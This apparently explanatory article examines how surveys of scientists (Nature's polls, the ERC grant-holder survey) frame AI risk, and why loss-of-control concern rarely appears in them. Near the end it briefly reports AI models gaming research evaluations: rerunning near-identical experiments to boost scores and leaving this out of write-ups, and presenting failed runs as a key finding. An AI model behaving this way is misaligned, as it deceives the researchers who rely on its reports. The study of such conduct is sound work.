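# Surveys of scientists about AI and where catastrophic concern appears in them

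## How surveys ask researchers about AI risk

In surveys of scientists about artificial intelligence, working researchers report how they use AI and what they hope or fear from it. These surveys became common in 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Respondents mostly worry about misinformation, factual errors, opaque methods, fraud and overreliance. Few mention loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. This may be because few scientists worry about it, or because few questionnaires gave them an occasion to bring it up. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at who wrote the questions and how.

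### Who runs the surveys, and why

Journals, publishers, research funders and university groups run most of these surveys. The journal *Nature* has polled its readers, and the European Research Council has polled its grant holders. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), a round-up of one week in September 2026, covers an Oxford University Press survey on disclosing AI use, the data company Clarivate's annual poll of libraries, and recommendations on AI skills for UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. Non-profit groups also run surveys. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* draws on answers from 4,003 researchers at American institutions and covers generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) among other topics.

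Publishers survey researchers about AI for practical reasons. They need rules for the manuscripts they receive, and many of them sell research tools. Oxford University Press revised its guidelines for authors and editors after surveying more than 2,600 researchers. Heaton (2026) reported in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* that 74% of the researchers were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, and 44% feared disclosure would harm how others saw their work.

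The publisher Wiley had done much the same a year earlier. According to NISO's summary of *ExplanAItions* (2025), Wiley's first study set out to look beyond sentiment at how researchers use AI, and to ask what part publishers could play. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, the company's announcement of its second study, reported that 73% of respondents wanted clear guidelines from publishers, and quoted an executive promising "clear guidance and purpose-built tools". The survey and more than 40 interviews shaped the guidelines Wiley released in October 2025, according to UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use* (2025). *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025) reported that Elsevier, whose products combine scientific content with what it calls "precision AI", had asked researchers what would raise their confidence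 in an AI tool.

Publishers ask mainly about tools and trust, which they can do something about. They can write a disclosure rule or build a tool that cites its references, but they can do almost nothing about human extinction and have little reason to ask about it. The answers are good evidence of what researchers want from publishers, but much weaker evidence of what they fear most. Some respondents still raise wider objections when they have room to comment. In the Oxford survey, a respondent who works on literature objected that AI rests on "the stolen work of artists and writers" and also raised a concern about the environment.

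### Three groups of worry

Researchers' worries fall into three groups. Harms to research include fraud, opaque methods, hallucinations (false or invented content that a model presents as fact) and poor reproducibility (other researchers cannot repeat a study and get the same result). Harms to society include misinformation, job losses and surveillance. Catastrophe covers loss of control over AI, human extinction and misuse that kills large numbers of people, for instance with an engineered virus. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI, and most of it is far from catastrophic. Existential risk is narrower than catastrophe and covers only human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

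Sorting real answers into these groups takes judgement. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted thousands of free-text answers from AI researchers into about fifty categories, several of which fit more than one of these groups. Their "malicious use" category covers intentional harm by criminals or members of the public, which would include both phishing and bioterrorism. They separate "existential risk" from "alignment and control", but their sample answer for the latter is about people making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests, which could describe a runaway superintelligence or a hospital's triage software. Fraud also fits more than one group, since it includes phone scams that use cloned voices to harm individuals as well as fabricated datasets that harm research.

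Survey answers matter to people who want physicists, biologists and other scientists to take up alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Persuading a scientist who doubts that loss of control is possible requires different arguments from persuading one who takes it seriously but has other priorities. The second attitude is common even among AI specialists. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 54% of respondents considered one statement of the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

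### Four question formats

In a rating question, respondents judge each item separately. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios, from deepfakes to a powerful AI system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe, and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. A respondent could rate every scenario extreme, and each scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of respondents. Someone who gives a high rating may think the scenario is likely, disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

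When a survey asks respondents to tick all that apply, an empty box may mean "no" or only that the respondent skimmed past the item. Pew Research Center (2019) noted that this design does not always give the same results as asking for a separate answer on each item. Its guide for questionnaire writers, *Writing Survey Questions*, recommends separate answers as generally more accurate, especially on sensitive subjects.

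A top-choice question lets respondents pick only their one or few greatest concerns. *Research Integrity in Scholarly Communications*, a 2026 Society for Scholarly Publishing poll of publishing organisations, asked respondents to choose three problems from a list of fourteen that included data fabrication, reproducibility and AI-invented references. This produces a ranking, which an organisation needs when deciding where to spend money, but it doesn't record a respondent's fourth-greatest concern, even if it was almost as great as the third.

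Respondents answer an open question in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" This open question also works as a top-choice question because it asks for only one thing. Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, argue that open questions reveal what is foremost in people's minds without suggesting options they had not been thinking about.

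Open-ended questions take effort both to answer and to analyze. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that respondents skip open questions more often than closed ones, and about 13% of O'Donovan and colleagues' final sample gave no open answer. Sorting the remaining answers took several rounds. One researcher drew 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team later settled on 51, assigning up to three to each answer. Pew Research Center also warns that people are much more likely to mention an idea in an open answer if it appeared in an earlier closed question.

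In a probability question, respondents give a numerical chance that an event will happen, such as human extinction caused by AI. Small changes in how the question is posed can change the answers greatly. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimated time until a 50% chance of this was 34 years when respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, but 17 years when they gave dates for fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which lay people's estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold between versions of the question. The estimates were much lower when people saw example odds of rare events.

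O'Donovan and colleagues object to the format itself, arguing that it treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future and masks how uncertain and divided they are. This objection is stronger against a headline average than against the full set of answers, where the disagreement is visible. Grace and colleagues themselves warn against taking the forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth.

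Asking scientists to rate a worry can give a very different result from asking them to name their greatest one. Suppose that 100 scientists answer a rating question and 30 of them are very worried about loss of control. The same 100 then name their single greatest worry. Of those 30, 14 name misinformation, 8 name errors in research, 5 name job losses and 3 name loss of control, which none of the other 70 name. A journalist could accurately write either that 30% of scientists are very worried about loss of control or that only 3% put it first.

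If the scientists must instead choose from a closed list, a fixed set of answers written in advance, and it offers only misinformation, errors, fraud and job losses, the 3 who fear losing control of AI have to pick something else. The survey then records zero scientists with that fear, as it would even if all 100 were very afraid of losing control.

Readers also cannot infer the 30 from the 3. The top-choice figure could have reached 30 if respondents had found misinformation, errors and job losses slightly less alarming, even if their views on loss of control had stayed the same. A scientist who is generally relaxed about AI might also name loss of control as a greatest worry while considering it minor.

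### Options, time horizon and scope

Pollsters have measured how leaving an item off a list changes people's answers, and the invented list is an extreme case. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% of voters who were given five options including it, and named by 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of voters given the list volunteered an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who had no list. An "other" box therefore offers little protection against omissions. In the rating question on eleven AI scenarios, 115 of 1,345 respondents added a scenario of their own.

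The label on an option also affects how many people choose it. In a 2002 Pew poll, 34% wanted President Bush to concentrate on foreign policy over domestic policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", 52% chose it. Support for "AI safety" and "losing control of AI" as survey options could easily differ in the same way.

Wording also sets the time horizon respondents have in mind and the scope, which may be their own work, science or society at large. Some of the clearest evidence on both comes from outside AI. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions of an open question about the greatest problem. When the question was about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment, compared with 7% for the world today and 14% for the world in the future. The figure reached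 25% when the question asked which future world problem would be the most serious "if nothing is done to stop it". Mentions of the economy or unemployment fell from 49% to 10% across the same four versions.

A further experiment with 3,486 people tested the wording changes separately. Asking about the world instead of the country increased mentions of global warming or the environment by about 10 percentage points, asking about the future instead of today increased them by 6, and the clause about nothing being done increased them by 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no detectable difference.

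Loss of control resembles global warming in that people who fear it mostly expect it in the future and on a world scale. A question about "your work" this year would probably lower its ranking even among scientists who take it seriously. Yeager and colleagues studied the American public and a problem already familiar from the news, so the shift could be larger or smaller for scientists and AI. They also did not regard the traditional question as flawed. People can sensibly have one priority for their country now and another for the world later.

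The publishing society's poll asks respondents to pick, from a list of research-integrity problems, those of greatest concern "for your organization today". That one sentence limits their answers to a list, a setting and a date. O'Donovan and colleagues' open question has no list, setting or date, so one respondent may think of this term's student essays and another of the next century.

### Who answers

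People who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, a problem called self-selection. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) used an experiment with five topics and five populations to test whether people agree more readily to take a survey when its topic interests them. They also tested whether payment weakens this tendency and whether the imbalance distorts the results. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) describes interest in the topic as a frequent explanation of survey errors. In a hypothetical group of 100 scientists, if the 30 who were very worried about AI were twice as likely to reply as the other 70, they would make up about 46% of the replies.

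A sample can also overrepresent enthusiasts. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied scientists enrolled in an OpenAI plan that gives academics access to ChatGPT. Because these scientists had signed up for an AI product, they are not a representative sample of scientists, and 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

A low response rate skews a survey's results only if people's reasons for replying are connected with their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants, had a response rate of 7.6%, and assume some self-selection among their respondents. Grace and colleagues paid participants and limited what people could tell about the subject before deciding whether to take part. Their response rate was 15%. Only about a tenth of their respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human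 AI, which makes it less likely that people with a cause to promote dominated the sample.

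## Nature's polls of its readers, 2023 to 2026

*Nature* published polls of researchers about AI in September 2023, May 2025 and June 2026. The first covered AI in research generally, the second covered its use in writing and reviewing papers, and the third covered how scientists feel about AI and whether they think its tools are worth the risk. Respondents' reported worries are mostly about the quality and honesty of research. The polls offer little evidence about whether respondents have catastrophic concerns, meaning fear of loss of control, extinction or AI-enabled mass harm.

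### The 2023 survey

For the first survey, *Nature* emailed over 40,000 researchers who had published between September and December 2022, and also invited readers of the *Nature Briefing* newsletter. *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* (Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 5% of the emailed scientists replied. At that rate, roughly 2,000 of the 2,728 responses came from the emails and the rest came through the newsletter. Of the respondents, 1,801 finished the questionnaire. Removing those who were not active researchers, or who had not said whether they studied or used AI, left 1,659.

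According to DailyAI's *Science journal Nature surveys 1,600 researchers about AI* (2023), 48% of respondents developed or studied AI, 30% used it in their research without developing it, and 22% did neither. Only 12% of the sample worked in computing or information sciences, so even if all of them developed or studied AI, about three-quarters of the respondents who did so came from other fields. Biomedical and health research was the largest field, at 18%, and the humanities made up 2%. Men made up 71% of the sample.

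Dorta-González and colleagues warn that scientists interested in AI were more likely to take part. They try to address this with regression, which compares groups of respondents while holding constant their field, career stage, region and involvement with AI. This is a sensible way to find out whether, say, younger respondents use AI more than older ones, but it can't show what the 95% of scientists who didn't answer the email think.

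Library Learning Space (2023) reported that more than half of respondents expected AI tools to be "very important" or "essential" to their fields within a decade. According to the French-language Canadian news site Pieuvre, the share was 75% among scientists who used AI without developing it and 42% among those who did not use it. Users outnumbered non-users by 30 to 22 in this sample, so the share for the two groups together was about 61%. With two non-users for every user, the same percentages would have given a combined share of 53%.

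*Nature* also asked about harms, first from AI in research and then from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. DailyAI lists these results:

| Subject | Harm | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI in research | More reliance on pattern recognition without understanding | 69% |
| AI in research | Bias or discrimination in results | 58% |
| AI in research | Easier fraud | 55% |
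| AI in research | Irreproducible research from careless use | 53% |
| Language models | Spread of misinformation | 68% |
| Language models | Easier plagiarism | 68% |
| Language models | Errors in research papers | 66% |

The first item is about scientists relying on a pattern found by a model without knowing what produced it. Jeffrey Chuang, who studies images of cancer, told *Nature* that AI "is challenging our existing standards for proof and truth". Two other items extend beyond research. Misinformation can mislead the public as well as other scientists, and Pieuvre's example of bias is medical diagnoses that have a history of sexism or racism.

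The four shares for AI in research add up to 235%, so respondents could endorse several harms and on average endorsed more than two. Each of the three harms from language models was endorsed by 66% to 68% of respondents, so almost any of the three could have come first if respondents had been asked to pick only one.

Many of the same people saw benefits. DailyAI reports that 66% thought AI provided faster ways to process data and 55% thought it saved time and money. A respondent could agree with every harm on the list and still consider AI good for science overall.

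It is unclear whether *Nature* also asked about an existential threat. DailyAI, Pieuvre and *The use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scholarly Communication* (Nassi-Calò, 2025) mention no such question, but all three report only some of the results. The question numbers in Dorta-González and colleagues' paper go up to 32, but it analyses only 11 of the questions, none about harms. Without the full questionnaire, nobody can cite the survey as evidence either that 1,600 scientists chose not to name extinction or that they had no chance to.

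### The 2025 poll on writing papers

The May 2025 poll had about 5,000 respondents and, according to Library Learning Space (2025), focused on writing and reviewing manuscripts. Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* reports that most respondents accepted AI for editing or translation but disagreed about using it to draft papers or reviews. Relatively few had used AI to prepare a manuscript, and those who had often did not disclose it. Because the poll was about manuscripts, respondents would have had little occasion to mention catastrophic concerns about AI.

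### The 2026 poll

In June 2026 *Nature* published 1,907 scientists' answers to broader questions about AI. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds* reports that almost 48% felt negative about AI, 30% felt positive and 22% felt neutral. When asked about using tools such as language models to help analyse data and scientific literature, 63% said the risks outweighed the benefits. But almost 60% believed they would fall behind if they did not use AI tools in their work.

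If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents must have held both of the last two views. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student who works on clinical prediction models, told *Nature* that researchers who want to keep up with others are "left without a choice" about adopting some tools. This kind of resentment can grow as AI becomes more useful, because researchers are under more pressure to adopt a tool when it gives their competitors an advantage.

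Many of the critics also used AI. A quarter of respondents used AI models for research daily, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never did. In total, 66% used AI at least monthly, so at least 29% of the sample used it that often and also thought the risks of using it on data and literature outweighed the benefits. They may have used it for other tasks, such as writing code, or used it on data and literature despite their view of the risks.

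The share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits was 15 percentage points larger than the share who felt negative about AI, so at least 15% of respondents objected to a particular use of AI without disliking AI in general. When it came to AI's current effect on science, 31% saw it as negative and 23% as positive. The other 46% gave neither answer.

The *Daily Caller News Foundation* article gives the number of respondents but no recruitment method or response rate. A random sample of 1,907 scientists would have a margin of error of about two percentage points for a figure near 50%, but that margin does not account for self-selection. If scientists who disliked AI were twice as likely to reply as others, 48% of the sample would correspond to only about 32% of the scientists *Nature* invited. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply, the true share would be above 48%.

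*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the more than 600 scientists surveyed used some form of AI every day, compared with a quarter in *Nature*'s poll. Most of the paper's authors work at Google, and its question may have covered more kinds of AI, so the gap could come from the sample, the wording or both.

The answer options also matter. In a 2024 survey by the publisher Elsevier, only 1% of researchers felt negative about AI and 48% had "mixed feelings", according to Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024). *Nature*'s three reported categories (positive, negative and neutral) add up to 100%, with no separate category for mixed feelings. A scientist with both strong hopes and strong fears would have had to choose one of the three, and some of the 48% of *Nature*'s respondents who felt negative might have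 chosen "mixed" if they could.

### Disliking AI tools and fearing catastrophe

People can feel negative about AI for many reasons, most of them unrelated to catastrophe. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* lists the most common criticisms of generative AI in research: its output is not good enough for specialised work, it causes social or environmental harms, and it threatens research ethics and the integrity of the scholarly record. Someone could make all of these criticisms without believing that people might lose control of AI.

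Complaints about the quality of AI's output can even go with less fear of losing control of it, because that fear usually starts from the belief that AI is, or will soon be, very capable. A biologist who finds that a chatbot invents references may conclude that AI is overrated, and so that a system capable of escaping human control is far-fetched. A colleague who relies on AI every day and is impressed by it may find the danger easier to believe, while still answering that they feel positive about AI.

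Many AI specialists fear where the technology leads. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Since these researchers chose AI as their profession, their answers give no reason to think that scientists who dislike AI tools fear catastrophe more than those who like them.

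For the 63% result, *Nature* asked about the risks of using AI tools to help analyse data and literature. Respondents would naturally have thought of a missed paper, a false summary or a faulty statistical test. Scientists can avoid many of these risks in their own work by checking the output or by not using the tool, even if the work then takes longer. But a laboratory that never used AI would be just as exposed to a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could stop.

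A headline saying that 63% of scientists think AI's risks outweigh its benefits would therefore present a judgement about two research tasks as a judgement about AI as a whole. News coverage can encourage the same mistake by placing different risks side by side. The *Daily Caller News Foundation* article ends by mentioning that security experts and AI executives had called for safeguards against biological threats from AI, but none of the poll results in the article concerns such threats.

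Scientists who feel negative about AI could still be more worried about catastrophe than their colleagues. General distrust of technology companies, for example, might produce both attitudes. But the reported results include no question about catastrophe, so they cannot be used to test this or to estimate how many scientists fear loss of control.

In October 2026 ICTA-UAB, an environmental research institute in Barcelona, asked some of its senior researchers three separate questions: how worried they were about AI, which risk concerned them most in their own field, and whether AI had advanced their work (*How do researchers feel about the potential impacts of AI on research?*, 2026). A few researchers at one institute don't represent scientists in general, but a larger poll could use the same design. A respondent could then say they were very worried about AI, name poor data as the main risk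 in ecology, and report that AI had sped up their research.

### Why the three polls do not form a trend

The polls asked different questions, so they don't establish that scientists have become more negative about AI. In 2023, more than half expected it to be very important or essential, and in 2026, almost half felt negative about it. The same scientist could give both answers, since someone who expects AI to become essential to their field may dislike it for that reason. The 2025 poll isn't comparable with either, because approval of AI for translating a manuscript measures neither its expected importance nor general feeling about it.

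The 63% who saw more risk than benefit in 2026 also cannot be compared with a 2023 figure. Respondents to the 2023 survey selected harms and benefits separately, and the reported results do not include a question weighing one against the other.

The figures on AI use are the most comparable. In 2023, Dorta-González and colleagues found, 6% of respondents used generative AI at work every day and 33% had never used it. In 2026, the figures were 25% and 34%. The questions differed, because in 2023 *Nature* asked about tools "such as" ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, and in 2026 about AI models used for research. Daily use has probably still risen, since wording alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The nearly identical shares of non-users are harder to interpret. They could reflect a stable group of scientists who refuse to use AI. Alternatively, the 2023 sample, which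 included many AI developers, may have understated non-use at the time, and the true share may have fallen since.

A change in who answers can look like a change of opinion. Suppose that in both years 20% of scientists who work on AI feel negative about it, along with 60% of everyone else. If 48% of the sample work on AI, as in 2023, then 41% of the sample would feel negative. If only 20% work on AI, 52% would feel negative. The negative share would rise by 11 percentage points even though neither group had changed its view. To measure a real change, *Nature* would have to ask similar samples the same questions.

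All three polls came before a shift in the public debate about AI. Respondents to the most recent one had answered by June 2026. That October, ICTA-UAB introduced its own researchers' answers by saying that the conversation about AI had "turned existential" that month, with warnings from people who build the systems.

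## The European Research Council's survey of grant holders

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, asked grant holders how they used AI and what they expected of it by 2030. The resulting report, *Foresight* (2023), includes the full questionnaire in an annex. This makes it easier to judge whether respondents had a chance to mention catastrophe, which is unclear from the published results of *Nature*'s polls. The questionnaire listed ten risks. Loss of control was not among them, although one mentioned biohazards and lethal drugs.

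### Who answered

ERC staff searched a list of 14,829 funded projects for terms related to AI, checked the matches and added projects that colleagues knew of. They identified 1,046 projects that developed AI, used it or studied its effects. Of the 1,034 researchers who held these grants, 300 (29%) answered the survey between 16 October and 12 November 2023. Half of the respondents worked in the physical sciences and engineering, 29% in the social sciences and humanities, and 18% in the life sciences. The other 3% held Synergy grants, which the ERC gives to teams.

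The response rate was far higher than the roughly 5% that *Nature* got from its emails that year. If the 300 were a random sample of the 1,034, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, but grant holders with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Researchers whose projects had no connection with AI could not take part. Agence Europe's *European Research Council explores opportunities and risks of using AI in science* described the report as drawing on a survey of 1,034 grant recipients, a figure readers could easily mistake for the number who replied.

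The ERC prepared the report with the European Commission's research department to inform official scientific advice on AI. That advice appeared in March 2024 as the European Commission's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*. Most of the survey's items cover matters relevant to that advice, such as whether researchers have the skills, data and computing power to use AI, and which ethical rules they want.

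### Ten risks by 2030

Each risk item completed the sentence "By 2030 the use of AI in the scientific process will ..." Respondents rated each statement highly likely, likely, unlikely or highly unlikely, or answered that they did not know.

| Risk | Highly likely | Likely or highly likely |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and discriminatory uses, such as mass surveillance | 37% | 79% |
| Opacity and poor replicability | 35% | 71% |
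| Bias | 28% | 71% |
| Inequality among researchers and organisations | 29% | 68% |
| Reliance on correlations | 24% | 66% |
| Misuse, such as biohazards or lethal drugs | 27% | 64% |
| Concentration of AI development outside the EU | 20% | 63% |
| Less diverse AI research because large companies dominate | 24% | 61% |
| Shortage of AI skills and specialists | 20% | 55% |
| Loss of scientific jobs to AI | 11% | 33% |

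The opening words limited respondents to science and the next seven years. The report also defines AI broadly enough to include expert systems and Bayesian statistics, and a grant holder thinking of a statistical model would hardly worry about being unable to switch it off. But the ERC didn't keep strictly to science. The item with the highest figure in the table mentioned mass surveillance and social scoring, which governments and companies carry out. An item on loss of control would have fitted the list at least as well.

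Respondents rated only how likely each outcome was, but the report describes the results as levels of concern. It calls intrusive uses and opacity "the most worrying prospects" and job losses the least concerning. A young researcher might think it unlikely that AI will take scientific jobs by 2030 and still fear it more than anything else on the list. The distinction matters even more for catastrophe, because someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 5% would have to call it "highly unlikely" even if they considered it the most important risk of all. If loss of control had been on the list, the share of respondents who rated it likely could have been low even if many feared it.

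The item on opacity combines two problems that don't always occur together: science that is hard to replicate and science that is hard to understand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check, but nobody can read the proof in the ordinary way. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*,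 Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A respondent who had foreseen science that was easy to replicate but impossible to understand could not have expressed this by rating the ERC's item.

AI can also help with replication. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics papers, using the papers' published data and code. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy doesn't necessarily overturn a paper's conclusion, but few human researchers would have had time to check so many papers.

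### The item on biohazards and lethal drugs

Only one of the ten items, on misuse, let respondents express fear of mass harm. Its full wording was "Enhance the risk of misuse (e.g. bio hazard, lethal drugs development, etc.)". Of the respondents, 27% considered this highly likely, 37% likely, 18% unlikely and 2% highly unlikely. The other 16% did not know, one of the largest "don't know" shares among the ten items.

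Respondents were judging whether AI would increase a risk, so the 64% who answered "likely" or "highly likely" did not necessarily expect anyone to make a biological weapon. A chemist who thought that AI would raise the yearly chance of a mass poisoning from one in a million to two in a million could correctly answer "highly likely" without being worried by it. The "etc." could also cover lesser harms, such as a new recreational drug that kills a few users. Some of those who answered "unlikely" may have feared misuse after 2030, or by people with no connection to science. The share of respondents who feared AI-enabled mass harm could therefore be higher or lower than 64%.

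Among respondents, 60% in the physical sciences, 60% in the life sciences and 72% in the social sciences and humanities thought it likely that AI would increase the risk of misuse. The life scientists' lower figure is weak reassurance, even though they presumably know most about biohazards, because only about 54 of them took part, which gives the figure a margin of error of about 13 points. Even the gap between the physical sciences and the social sciences and humanities is no larger than its margin of error of about 12 points.

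Respondents in the social sciences and humanities were also more likely to cite other risks. Among them, 82% cited inequality among researchers, compared with 64% in the physical sciences and 56% in the life sciences. Similarly, 72% cited the dominance of large companies, compared with 58% in the physical sciences and 45% in the life sciences. Their answer on misuse may therefore reflect a more critical view of AI in general rather than a particular concern about weapons.

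### The three main risks of generative AI

A separate question asked respondents to select up to three risks of generative AI from a list of eight. They most often chose the spread of false information or inaccurate scientific knowledge (62%), followed by damage to research integrity (50%), overreliance on AI (46%), intellectual property (37%) and dependence on commercial providers (35%). Fewer chose the need for wider data access (16%), the dilution of responsibility (16%) or danger to peer review (13%).

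Misuse for biohazards or lethal drugs was not on this list, so the survey cannot show how respondents would have ranked it against false information. They could choose "other" and write in a risk, but only 1% did, or about three people. The shares add up to 277%, so most respondents used all three of their choices on listed risks.

The order also varied by field. Life scientists chose false information more often than respondents in the social sciences and humanities did (72% against 56%), and chose dependence on commercial providers less often (19% against 45%).

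The ERC's report misreads a matching question, which asked respondents to choose up to three benefits. Because only 13% chose the ability to pose hypotheses and suggest new research directions, the report concludes that only 13% believed generative AI could do this by 2030. But a respondent could have been sure that it would and still have thought three other benefits were more important. Many respondents used two of their choices on saving time on repetitive work (85%) and reducing language barriers (75%).

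### Forecasts of autonomous research

When the ERC asked whether AI would conduct a scientific process autonomously "end-to-end" by 2030, 76% of respondents called it unlikely or highly unlikely, and 54% said the same of AI-based publication and peer review. But 88% thought AI would accelerate science, and 81% expected collaboration between people and AI to become widespread. The questionnaire listed autonomous research under "opportunities and benefits", so respondents were not asked to rate it as a risk.

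Research Professional News (2023) reported that most researchers who worked with AI thought it would help their profession rather than replace it. Chemistry World's *Artificial intelligence could 'revolutionise' chemistry but researchers warn of hype* emphasised that respondents thought human experts would still be needed. Both articles fairly describe what the grant holders expected in late 2023.

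Since then, AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. Two weeks after the Riemann proof, OpenAI published an AI disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The conjecture was that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. The release includes a counterexample that passed the Lean checker, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

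People contributed to both results. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) recounts that Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, starting from a simpler setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. One of OpenAI's two proofs about the four-dimensional sphere uses a tool that Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) describes the proof as following a research programme that Morrison helped develop.

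AI agents have also carried out whole projects, though on less famous questions. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. The human operators chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents were good at finding mistakes, including their own, but produced few new ideas.

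The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave AI models the work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. For example, in an earlier round of tests described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

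Inventing a method is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a technique for training AI, then compared the results with a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The better one achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after an adjustment for its slower training. More chip time might not have helped much, since *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which also tested AI agents on whole research projects, concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck.

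Good evidence also supports the assistant role that most grant holders predicted. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and asked them to make a training program run faster. Those with the stronger model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the weaker one achieved in eight hours.

Whether the 76% were right depends on what counts as conducting research end to end. The questionnaire set no standard of quality, so the 936 agents arguably met the description more than three years before the deadline, even though people chose their topics. If the phrase means original work as good as a capable scientist's, with no human help, AI could not yet do this reliably in late 2026. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics and computing, where a computer can check the result. AI cannot as easily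 speed up biology experiments, which need cells, animals or patients.

The forecasts also depend on what institutions will allow. In March 2026 the ERC ruled that its reviewers may not use AI to summarise grant proposals, assess their merit or draft evaluations, according to the council's *ERC clarifies limits on AI use in grant evaluation*. Grant holders who thought AI-based peer review unlikely could therefore be right about the ERC even if AI becomes an excellent reviewer.

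### Expecting an assistant and fearing loss of control

People who fear loss of control usually have in mind an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without anyone checking each one. A grant holder who expected AI in 2030 to be cleaning data and drafting papers under supervision had little reason to fear loss of control by then. The same person might have feared that it would happen by 2050, but the questionnaire covered only the years up to 2030.

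Autonomous research would also make loss of control more plausible, because AI systems that could do AI research without help might improve their successors faster than people could test them. Owen and Bye note that AI companies have said self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

But someone can believe in autonomous research without fearing loss of control. The agents in Maier's account did their own studies, but people still set their budgets and could have stopped them. An AI that only assists can also escape proper supervision. Both models in Owen and Bye's main test reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would improve their scores, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. The researchers noticed because they checked the work closely, which a busy scientist might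 not do.

AI can be misused without being autonomous, since an assistant that helps a chemist design a medicine could also help a poisoner. In line with this, at least 40% of the grant holders thought that AI was unlikely to do research on its own by 2030 and likely to increase the risk of misuse, assuming everyone answered both items.

### A remark about humans becoming irrelevant

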